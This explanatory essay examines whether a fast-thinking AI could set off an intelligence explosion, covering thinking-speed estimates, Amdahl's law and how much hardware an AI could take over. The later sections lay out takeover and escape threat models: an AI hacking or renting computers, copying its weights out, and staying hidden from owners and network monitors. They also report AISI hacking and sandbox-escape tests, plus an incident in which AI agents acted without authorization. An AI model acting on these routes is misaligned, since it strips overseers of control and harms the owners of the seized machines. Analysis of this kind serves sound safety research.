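# Could a Fast-Thinking AI on the Internet Set Off an Intelligence Explosion, and Do Later Bottlenecks Matter?

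## The argument, the objection and the reply

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence improves artificial intelligence, each gain making the next one easier, until machines far surpass people. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. He thought it more likely than not that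 someone would build one before 2000, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from him.

Good's inference concerns only design ability. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel observe in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) that it has more to do with how the explosion begins than with how far it goes. It does not involve factories, networks or governments. Later writers, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, added these and turned the inference into a prediction about who ends up in control of the physical world.

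### The argument in five premises

1. **The AI thinks much faster than people.** The relevant quantity is serial speed: how many dependent steps of thought, each needing the one before, fit into a given time. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers drew the picture in *What about the Singularity?* (2006). His laboratory finishes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday, everyone goes off to celebrate, and they come back at noon on Monday. If the AI runs a million times faster than a person, those 72 hours have given it more than 8,200 years to think.

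2. **It can use many networked computers.** A hardware overhang is computing power that already exists and that a new AI could put to use at once, by renting it or by breaking into poorly defended machines. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, set this against human evolution. The brains of our ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

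3. **It improves itself without waiting for new chips.** Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, named the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from spending its abilities on improving itself. Short cycles matter more here than big gains. An investment that multiplies ability a hundredfold in a year looks splendid, but a gain of a tenth of one percent every hour, reinvested each time, comes to more than six-thousandfold over the same year. An AI with that choice would rewrite its software and leave chip factories for later. Whether such small gains would keep coming is, of course, the point in dispute.

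4. **It turns network access into physical power.** The physical-capability threshold is the point at which an AI can rearrange matter and industry on a large scale without needing people's consent. Yudkowsky's best-known route starts with custom proteins that the AI orders by email from commercial laboratories, but any route would serve.

5. **It does all this before people can respond.** Yudkowsky puts the reaction time of governments and bureaucracies at weeks or months, and that of individuals, who have less power, at minutes or seconds.

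If all five hold, the AI decides what happens next and people do not.

The first three premises can partly stand in for one another. By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster hardware to be a key factor once an explosion was under way, and put more weight on better algorithms. Loosemore and Goertzel instead regard extra speed as the mundane and reliable route, since improvements in depth of thought may run into limits that nobody yet understands. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs of merely human ability, if they were numerous enough, could be a match for civilization while acting only through the Internet. The last two premises have no such substitutes, because an AI that thinks for 8,200 subjective years but affects nothing outside its computers has not taken control of anything.

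### The objection and the reply

Critics answer that the world changes only as fast as experiments and construction allow, however fast an AI thinks. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this argument in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. Kelly grants that a smarter-than-human AI may well emerge on the Internet by 2045, but predicts that not much will happen the next day. Cells metabolize at their own pace, so experiments on aging take months or years no matter who designs them. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would need someone to build a collider before they could learn anything new about subatomic particles. Each of these is a bottleneck, a step that limits the pace of the whole project however fast the other steps become. If a ten-year project consists of one year of thinking and nine years of waiting for experiments and construction, an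 AI that does the thinking in an afternoon still needs nine years to finish it.

Defenders reply that many of these difficulties would arise after the physical-capability threshold, too late to change what is important about the outcome. This can be called the mootness reply. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI with molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines that build things, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely) would have such a lead in technology, independence and speed that events would depend mainly on its preferences, and its growth beyond that point is "mostly irrelevant to present-day policy". Timing matters in the same way when someone buys a house. A bank's refusal of the mortgage can prevent the sale, but finding on moving day that the piano will not fit through the front door does not undo it.

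So the reply meets only part of Kelly's objection. An AI could run the planet for centuries without delivering immortality, one of his main examples, and a defender can fairly set that delay aside because it comes after the threshold. But an AI may also need experiments, deliveries and machines to reach the threshold in the first place, and the reply does not address those delays. Later bottlenecks could also matter if an AI that had gained great physical power could not keep its own power stations and chip supply going, because it might then lose what it had gained.

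### Three questions about speed

Much of the disagreement comes from people arguing about "speed" without settling what is supposed to be fast.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. The economist Robin Hanson reports on his blog Overcoming Bias that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used different ranges in his book *Superintelligence*: minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. By Hanson's account, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. An explosion in Good's sense need not be fast. Loosemore and Goertzel would still call it an explosion if AI took a century to reach a thousand times the human level, because the world would be very different ever after.

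The physical world can change at a different pace from AI capability. It can lag behind, since an AI might overtake every living mathematician in a week without adding a single chip factory. It can also speed up without any superhuman mind. Hanson has modeled an economy whose workers are software copies of human brains, none of them smarter than a person. By Yudkowsky's account, he expects such an economy to double in size every month to every year, compared with about every fifteen years at present.

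The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer change the outcome, whether or not anything visible has happened. It may arrive when one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, and it need not coincide with the physical-capability threshold. One reader argued in the comments on *Hard Takeoff* that people would have no chance to react even if the takeoff lasted six months, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to act. If so, people could lose control while every factory and laboratory was still working as usual. This is a conjecture, and it depends on how well people can monitor what their computers are doing.

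Kelly's evidence is mostly about how fast the physical world changes, while much of the case for an explosion is about how fast capability grows. Neither is enough to establish whether people would keep control for long. Anyone who thinks they would lose it must also explain how an AI would turn faster thinking into power, and anyone who thinks slow factories would protect them must explain how the delay would give them a chance to intervene.

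### The debate and its scope

Most of these positions took shape in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts, now collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" is slang for a very rapid explosion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change, with many people improving many technologies, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might get far ahead of everyone else, and his 2013 report recast the dispute as a question about returns on investment. Hanson was unpersuaded by Bostrom's 2014 book, and compared its premise to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging one by himself and waving it about in the town square. The debate revived in 2025 and 2026, after AI companies had begun to use AI in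 their own research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI automates that research, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns.

What an AI could do is a separate question from what it would want. Yudkowsky recommends setting the second question aside at first and asking how fast an AI could improve if it were trying as hard as possible. If even that rate is slow, there is little point in designing an AI that prefers to hold back. If the rate is fast, the result could still be good or bad, depending, in his view, on the AI's goals. Good also saw that capability does not settle the outcome. His line about the last invention ends with a condition: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* points out that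 most quotations leave this condition out.

The premises are easiest to judge in an order where each answer informs the next. Thinking speed comes first because it sets the scale for the rest. For an AI thinking at Kuipers's millionfold rate, a three-day delivery is the 8,200-year wait described earlier. Hardware supply is second because it determines how many such minds can run, and their speed and number together determine how much work can go into self-improvement. The next questions are what physical foothold the AI could gain, how long experiments, machines and permissions would delay it, and whether it could continue without the human economy. The mootness reply comes last because nobody can sort difficulties into earlier and later ones without some idea of where the threshold is.

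Going step by step also prevents an evasion that Yudkowsky complains about. In some debates, he notes, one side says that an explosion does not matter because monitoring will prevent it, then says that a failure of monitoring does not matter because an explosion is impossible, so neither claim is properly examined. Defenders of the argument can also argue in a circle, saying that delays do not matter because the AI will already have won, and that the AI will win because delays do not matter.

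## Estimating how fast the AI would think

Estimates of how fast an AI would think range from roughly human speed to millions of times faster. Most of the spread comes from disagreement over what counts as a step of thought.

Yudkowsky explains serial speed by observing that time separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first. Treating time as an economic resource, he defines it as "the ability for events to happen one after another". Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity. The chipmaker Intel could, with some strain, have doubled its research staff, but it has not tried to halve the time between chip generations that way. Yudkowsky infers that the company expects its best future discoveries to build on ones it has yet to make.

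Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. Neuroscientists call this the "hundred-step rule". Recognizing a face may take billions of operations, but the brain must do nearly all of them in parallel.

Computers can run far longer chains of sequential steps than people can. Yudkowsky writes that if people had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the longest possible conversation would contain about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 can perform about a hundred trillion events in a day, each of which can depend on the one before. He concedes that multiplying two numbers is a rather simple event. A remark takes vastly more work, so the count shows that a computer has room for very long chains of thought, but not how many thoughts would fit.

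### Clock speed and thinking speed

The best-known comparison is between a 2 GHz processor, which ticks two billion times a second, and neurons, which fire 100 to 200 times a second. The ratio is 10 to 20 million, and people often take it for an AI's advantage in thinking speed.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Ege Erdil, 2024) estimates how fast a large language model can run on an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time. The chip's clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but reading from its nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work near full capacity. A large language model has something like 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and each multiplication has to wait for the previous one. At 100 microseconds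 each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds to produce one token, the word or piece of a word that the model writes at each step. The model can therefore write about 50 tokens a second in sequence. It can serve many users at once, but that does not speed up any single chain of thought.

A chip ticks about 28 million times in the 20 milliseconds it takes to produce one token, which is enough to cancel the speed advantage implied by the classic ratio. A more generous count compares sequential multiplications with neuron firings. At fifty tokens a second, the model does 10,000 multiplications in sequence each second, against 100 firings. That is a hundredfold advantage if one multiplication contributes as much to a thought as one round of firing, but nobody knows whether it does. Erdil concluded that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

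The comparison makes more sense as a claim about what hardware could eventually do. Suppose a chip needed 1,000 consecutive clock cycles to reproduce one firing of a neuron. At 1 GHz, it would still run 10,000 times as fast as a neuron that fires 100 times a second. But this assumes a separate circuit for every neuron, all running in parallel, whereas today's chips run an entire network on a much smaller number of shared circuits.

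### The speed of current models

In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 94 tokens a second, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 67, all at their highest settings. Ninety tokens are roughly 68 English words. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about four, and a commenter under Erdil's post estimates that fast typists type about one. A leading model producing 90 tokens a second therefore writes about 27 times as fast as a person talks, 17 times as fast as a person reads and 68 times as fast as a fast typist types.

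Writing speed is only a rough guide to thinking speed, because models spend many of their tokens on working notes and people do much of their thinking without words. The speed at which work gets finished is a better guide, but the usual benchmark for long tasks does not measure it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer. A model that completes one of those 31 may have needed ten minutes or ten days.

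Artificial Analysis reported in late November that the top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, took an average of 41.5 minutes per task on its benchmark index, and the second-ranked model took 14.1 minutes. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines this time as the number of tokens a model writes divided by its speed, so it excludes time spent waiting for other software. A person who needs an eight-hour day for a comparable task would be about 12 times slower than Fable 5.2 and 34 times slower than the second-ranked model. This is only an illustration, since the tasks vary and the timings include failures, but the ratios are roughly similar to those from comparing writing speeds.

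These figures are very different from those in the usual illustrations. At a millionfold speed-up, a year of thought takes about 31.5 seconds. Yudkowsky jokes in a footnote about an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for its custom-ordered proteins, which implies a speed-up of about 1.8 million times. The table shows both examples recalculated at 2026 speeds.

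| Speed-up over a person | A year of thought takes | Four days contain |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (Fable 5.2 against an eight-hour task) | 30 days | 7 weeks |
| 27 (leading models against human speech) | 13.5 days | 3.5 months |
| 470 (fastest model listed, against speech) | 19 hours | 5 years |
| 1,000,000 (Kuipers's figure) | 31.5 seconds | 11,000 years |
| 1,800,000 (Yudkowsky's joke) | 17 seconds | 20,000 years |

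At 27 times human speed, the AI would get less than three months of thinking out of Kuipers's weekend, instead of 8,200 years. It would get more done in that time than a person would, because it does not stop for nights and weekends. Four days of continuous thinking at this speed come to about 2,600 hours, or 65 forty-hour weeks, which is more than a year of full-time work. That is a serious advantage over any human team, but far less than a civilization's worth of thought.

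The fastest AI and the most capable AI are currently different systems. The 470 in the table belongs to Celeris-1, which writes 1,581 tokens a second but has no score on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index. The fastest model with a score writes 428 tokens a second and scores 14, while Gemini 4 Carbon writes 89 tokens a second and scores 60.

### How much faster it could become

Customers can already pay for extra speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token, so a customer with a fixed budget gets half as much thinking, but sooner.

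In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2025) lists ways to make models much faster still. Developers could prune the model, shorten its working notes, design programming languages that take fewer tokens, run chips at higher clock speeds with heavier cooling, or wire a finished model directly into silicon. He starts from a mid-sized model that, running on specialized chips, wrote 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. With all the improvements combined, he would not be surprised if the same task took about ten milliseconds. That would be another 150 times faster, or nearly 70,000 times the speed of human speech. Part of the gain would come from writing shorter programs, though, so it would not carry over to every kind of thinking. The estimate is also an informed guess, since nobody has yet combined these techniques.

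A millionfold speed-up may be physically possible with enough hardware. In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated how much it would take. A model with 175 billion weights would need a separate multiplier for each weight. An Nvidia H100 chip has about 560,000 multipliers, so one very fast copy of the model would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. Erdil thought this was speculative, partly because signals would take time to cross such a large area. The engineer replied that designers could divide the model among thousands of chips connected by optical links, but didn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because running many slower copies on the same silicon would make more money.

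An AI might also start out slow if it is already running on much of the available computing power when it reaches human ability, leaving little to speed it up. Yudkowsky could not rule this out in 2013, though he noted that an AI with lots of hardware and poor algorithms would have the most to gain from better algorithms. A slow start looks less likely in 2026, since AI models already write faster than people.

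Yudkowsky has changed his mind about whether speed would keep growing during an explosion. At seventeen, he asked what would happen to the steady doubling of computer speeds once computers were doing the research. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) quotes the argument in full in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. If chip designers need two years to double computing speed, AI designers of human ability also need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so they need one year for the second doubling, six months for the third, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed reaches infinity. Hutter found this the most compelling argument for a runaway, although he expected physical limits to stop it short of infinity.

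Yudkowsky had moved away from this argument by 2013, partly because the number of sequential steps a processor could take per second had hardly risen since 2004, despite Intel's new factories. He still expected very fast thinking eventually, because processors are already so fast and the first human-designed AIs would probably waste a huge number of steps. Removing that waste could greatly increase effective speed, though perhaps only once. Erdil's figure of 28 million clock ticks per token fits this later view well, since it leaves a lot of room for an AI to think faster by using fewer ticks per token, without waiting for a faster clock.

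### Speed, copies and quality

A company with a thousand times the computing power can run one copy of a model faster, run more copies, or run a better model. These options have different effects, though people often speak as if they were the same.

For some purposes, having more workers is nearly equivalent to having faster ones. Hanson's model of an economy of software workers, as Yudkowsky describes it, lets owners convert computers freely into human-equivalent skilled labor. Labor is then a single quantity, so a thousand workers at normal speed count the same as one working a thousand times faster. This is reasonable for an economy full of separate jobs. For example, a thousand sets of accounts need a thousand accountants' worth of work, and it hardly matters who does which.

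Treating many people as equivalent to one faster thinker is less reasonable for a chain of discoveries. Programmers say that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and Yudkowsky believes science works in much the same way. The number of scientists has grown enormously, yet he thinks the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admits that he knows most of the fields involved only from a distance.

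Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the Internet in 1999 against more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The crowd played far better than its best members would have alone, and Kasparov called it the greatest game in the history of chess, but he still won. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that minds combine poorly when they can share ideas only through speech. As he acknowledges, the evidence is weaker because Kasparov was reading the crowd's discussion forum, while the crowd had no access to his thinking.

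Whether many copies of an AI would do better than many people depends on why adding more people helps so little. If the problems have to be solved in order, a million copies of an AI would run into the same limit as a million scientists. If the cause is human institutions and slow communication, the copies could do much better. They could duplicate a skill instead of teaching it, or give a half-finished analysis to a hundred copies that each continue it differently. Yudkowsky finds the second explanation more plausible, but both probably apply, to degrees that vary by field.

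More copies and faster thinking can also partly substitute for quality. Gwern suggests running ten copies of a fast model on the same problem and using another to pick the best answer, which might match a model ten times the size. He also cites programs that beat skilled people at the strategy game StarCraft largely through faster reactions. But the trade-off gets worse at the extremes, and he thinks a somewhat smarter controller can make up for a lot of lost speed.

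Hutter doubts that speed and intelligence are the same thing, since people are more intelligent than dogs but not faster. If someone sped up a simulated world together with everyone in it, the inhabitants would notice no difference, except that the universe outside would seem to slow down. If only the thinker speeds up, it can reflect longer on each observation and should decide better, but it also gets fewer observations per hour of its own time, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from them. In tic-tac-toe, for example, once both players know the perfect strategy, the faster one just finishes sooner. Hutter grants that speed and intelligence are harder to separate in practice, because many search programs give better answers when they have longer to run. He also argues that adding more minds makes none of them individually smarter, and that a larger group does not reliably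 make better decisions.

A figure for thinking speed is of little use by itself. A claim that an AI does a thousand years of work in a year might mean that one mind runs at a thousand times human speed or that a thousand minds run at human speed. Only the single fast mind can get through a thousand years of discoveries in that year if each discovery depends on earlier ones.

### What faster thinking does to a whole project

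Few projects consist only of thinking. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If *p* is the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and *s* is the factor by which thinking speeds up, the whole project goes faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The first term in the denominator is the time everything else takes, which stays the same, and the second is the thinking time, which shrinks as *s* grows. S can therefore never exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

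| Share of thinking (*p*) | S at 27 times human speed | S at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 26 | 999 |

If thinking takes up nine years of a ten-year project, a millionfold speed-up cuts those nine years to less than five minutes. The remaining year still takes a year, so the project goes only about ten times faster. At 27 times human speed, which leading models already roughly reach in writing, the thinking takes four months and the whole project takes 16. Increasing the speed-up from 27 to a million therefore saves only four more months. The difference matters far more in a field such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thought (*p* is close to 1), and hardly at all in particle physics, where researchers spend years waiting for a collider.

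Amdahl wrote about adding processors, but his formula applies equally to adding copies of an AI. Here *p* is the share of the thinking that separate minds can do at the same time, and *s* is the number of copies. If *p* is four-fifths, a million copies finish the thinking only five times as fast as one copy.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a clever enough AI would try to raise it, perhaps by getting more out of existing data or redesigning the project to need fewer slow steps. Those gains would come from better thinking. An AI that merely carries out the human plan faster is limited to a speedup of 1/(1 − *p*), whatever its clock speed.

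## Estimating how much hardware it could use over the Internet

An AI would need more chips to think faster or to run more copies of itself. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* describes how an AI might get them quickly by "eating the Internet".

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and is improving itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take another fifty years. So it studies the code of operating systems and routers, then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet. He doubts that this would require what people call genius. Fairly low-grade reasoning about millions of bytes of machine code might be enough, since people are bad at reading such code. The AI could also stay within the law by finding a service with practically unlimited demand, renting huge amounts of computing power to provide it, and using only half of that power to pay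 the bills.

At first the AI's methods are no better than before, so the benefit of extra hardware depends on how good they already were. Yudkowsky would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, even on a computer the size of the Moon. For an AI somewhere between a brute-force chess program and a human player, he supposes that 10,000 times as much computing power might speed up its improvement only tenfold. That would still cut the fifty years to five, even if the gains did not lead to further gains.

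In Yudkowsky's comparison with human evolution, the AI expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. In 2008 nobody knew what sort of program such an AI would be. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks, and engineers know enough about their computing requirements to check both figures.

### One model on two networks

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a computer has to keep them in fast memory to run the network at a useful speed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so this estimate uses DeepSeek v3, an older Chinese model that anyone can download. It has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs nine of them. Most office computers have nothing comparable, but a high-end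 gaming card in a home computer has about 24 gigabytes, so about 30 such computers could hold the model.

Suppose each of the 30 home computers holds a few layers of the model. To write one token, the first computer does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the second, which does the same for the third, and so on. The next token cannot start until the last computer has finished. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that a message takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to travel between two computers on the Internet and back. If the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, each result takes 25 to arrive. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the typical upload speed of a home connection at 60 megabits a second. At that speed, sending a result of about 14 kilobytes adds 2 milliseconds. Thirty steps of 27 milliseconds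 take about 0.8 seconds per token, not counting the time spent on the calculations.

For data centers, Avraham and colleagues give delays of a few microseconds and connections between machines that carry tens of gigabytes a second. The table assumes 5 microseconds and 50 gigabytes a second.

| DeepSeek v3 (671 billion weights) | Home connections | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Machines or chips needed | 30 gaming computers | 9 H100 chips |
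| Network delay for each token | 0.8 seconds | 0.05 milliseconds |
| Time to send one copy of the weights | 25 hours | 13 seconds |
| Time for one exchange of training updates | 8 days | 2 minutes |

The home version generates little more than one token a second, which is less than half the speed at which a person talks. Leading models in data centers generate about 90. An AI of this kind would lose all of its advantage in thinking speed if it spread a single copy of itself across people's homes, though it could regain some by choosing computers that are close together. The machines could also work on other chains of thought while they wait, which could make their total output much higher. But each chain would still be slow, so this would help little with problems that have to be solved in order. A model small enough to fit on one gaming card would avoid the delays but would be less capable.

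Five minutes is a reasonable estimate for an AI spreading inside a data center, where copying the weights takes seconds, but it is far too short for one spreading between home computers, where uploading a single copy takes a day.

### Training and running models on the open Internet

Training a model is harder to spread across many computers than running one, because the computers have to keep synchronizing their changes to the weights. In the simplest method, every computer sends its proposed changes to the others after each step. Epoch AI calculates that a model like DeepSeek v3 would need about 235,000 such exchanges. Each exchange would take eight days over home connections, so training would take about 5,000 years.

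Engineers have found ways around most of this. Each computer can work alone for up to 500 steps before it exchanges data with the others, and it can compress what it sends, though both shortcuts reduce quality somewhat. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one group of machines to eight was like losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a single data center to reach the same result.

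Several groups have now trained models this way:

- **INTELLECT-2** (2025) used text from more than 800 machines to improve a model with 32 billion weights. The job suited the Internet well, because each machine could write by itself and needed new weights only now and then.
- **Covenant-72B** (2026) has 72 billion weights. Its developers report in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that it performs about as well as models of similar scale from data centers, although contributors could join and leave freely over ordinary connections.
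- **Pluralis-8B** (2026) has 8.6 billion weights. Avraham and colleagues trained it in 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. It got 63% as much training out of each unit of computing power as a data center would.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the Internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the biggest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B does not change this estimate much. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI had already counted. The computing power used for Internet training had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the biggest models, so Internet training would catch up in five or six years if both trends lasted. Epoch AI does not expect that to happen this decade,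 because it doubts that such projects can attract enough computers.

In all three projects, the computers' owners had chosen to take part. An AI using stolen machines would face the same slow connections and also have to hide from the owners.

### Where the chips are

The most useful hardware is in data centers. Epoch AI counted chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon at the end of 2025 and estimated a world total equal to about 15.7 million H100s. The largest single sites each held about 300,000, just under 2% of the total. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes such computing power as easy to detect and owned by a few organizations.

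Home computers are far more numerous, but gathering much computing power from them is hard. The largest volunteer project, Folding@home, simulates proteins using spare time on people's computers. At its peak it reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. By Epoch AI's figures, one of the largest AI data centers of 2025 could do over a hundred times as much.

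These totals limit how far an AI could expand. One that starts on a thousand H100s could in principle grow five-thousandfold, since that would take five million of them, or about a third of the world's supply at the end of 2025. An AI that already fills a site of 300,000 could grow only about fiftyfold, even if it seized every AI chip on Earth. In Yudkowsky's example, 10,000 times the hardware gave a tenfold speed-up. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, fifty times the hardware would speed up improvement only about 2.7 times, cutting the fifty-year wait to about 19 years instead of five. The exact relationship is a guess, but it is safer to say that the more hardware an AI needs to reach human ability, the less it can gain by spreading.

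### Hardware overhang

Whether there is a hardware overhang when powerful AI arrives depends on whether the hardware or the software comes first. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, if the hardware is already there when somebody writes the software, a great many powerful AIs could exist as soon as one does. If the software comes first, while suitable hardware is still expensive, there is no overhang.

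In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Anders Sandberg worked out what this means for an intelligence explosion. They begin with a common forecast that computers as powerful as the brain will soon be cheap and that software of human ability will follow within two decades. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg summarizes their conclusion that an early explosion is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one.

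How many copies of the first AI can run at once depends on whether the software or the hardware arrives last. If the software arrives last, chips have had years to become cheap and plentiful, so the first working program can run in huge numbers from its first day. For example, if the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives ten years after the hardware becomes affordable, the same budget will run 32 copies instead of one. If the hardware arrives last, developers already have a program and are waiting for a computer big enough to run it. The first AI then takes up the biggest computer available, and more copies appear only as fast as chips get cheaper.

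AI development in 2026 has some features of both cases. Companies train the largest models they can afford on chips they bought for the purpose, so there is no vast stock of unused hardware for the right program to exploit. In that respect hardware is limiting progress, and Shulman and Sandberg's argument suggests a gentler start. But a company can quickly switch its chips from one model to another. A site with 300,000 H100s can hold about 33,000 copies of a model the size of DeepSeek v3, and each copy can follow many chains of thought at once. Epoch AI also thinks a significant fraction of the world's AI computing power could be unused for long periods.

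An overhang can also appear after the AI is built. If better software halves the number of chips each copy needs, the same data center can run twice as many copies. Yudkowsky similarly suggested that people don't fully use the experimental data they already have. An AI that read old results more carefully could make progress without waiting for new equipment.

### Copying itself and breaking in

To spread without permission, an AI would have to get its weights out of the computer where they are stored, find suitable hardware to run on, and keep running there. In spring 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests that measure these abilities. In March 2026 it added SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether AI agents can take a first step by breaking out of the closed environments in which developers run them.

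Models have become much better at breaking into networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of the security tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

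On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from a much harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of its target in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically succeeded in a little over 15 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long and cost about two and a half times as much.

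The test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking. The network had automatic protection but no security staff or AI defenders to respond to an attack, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the test therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access to a live network. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and larger budgets or better tools might improve them.

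Real products are still harder to attack. The security company Irregular tested how well models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none in the highest category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% in each of the three lower categories.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems by accident during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. AISI disclosed an incident of its own, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organizations without authorization. So Yudkowsky's guess that breaking into poorly defended computers would not take genius has held up well. These tests and accidents provide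 much less evidence about whether an AI could run a large model on those computers for weeks.

### Keeping the hardware

An AI that steals computing power has to keep using the machines, which gives their owners more chances to notice than if it had copied a file and left. A stolen gaming computer gets hot, uses more electricity and runs its owner's games more slowly. If the AI takes over nine H100s in a data center, a paying customer can't use them, so the operator has a strong reason to investigate. Sending 671 gigabytes of weights also creates a lot of traffic, which anyone monitoring the network could notice.

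The AI therefore has to trade speed against safety from discovery. It can think quickly in a data center, but a few companies control the building and can turn off the power. It is harder to find and remove when it is spread across thousands of homes, but each large copy then thinks more slowly than a person.

Distributed systems can survive the loss of many machines. During the training of Pluralis-8B, computers joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run continued. An AI running on hacked home computers might also survive if some owners found it and removed it from their machines. But Pluralis also ran central services that decided which computers could join and saved copies of the work. A hidden network would need replacements for these services, and investigators could look for them.

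Renting avoids the risks of theft but requires money. In Yudkowsky's version, half the rented computers earn enough to pay for all of them, so each of those must earn at least twice its own rent. A much better AI might manage that for a time. But other companies will want to offer a service that profitable, which pushes its price down and the rent for chips up. An AI that tried to rent a third of the world's supply of chips would also have to outbid the largest technology companies, and people would want to know who was renting so much.

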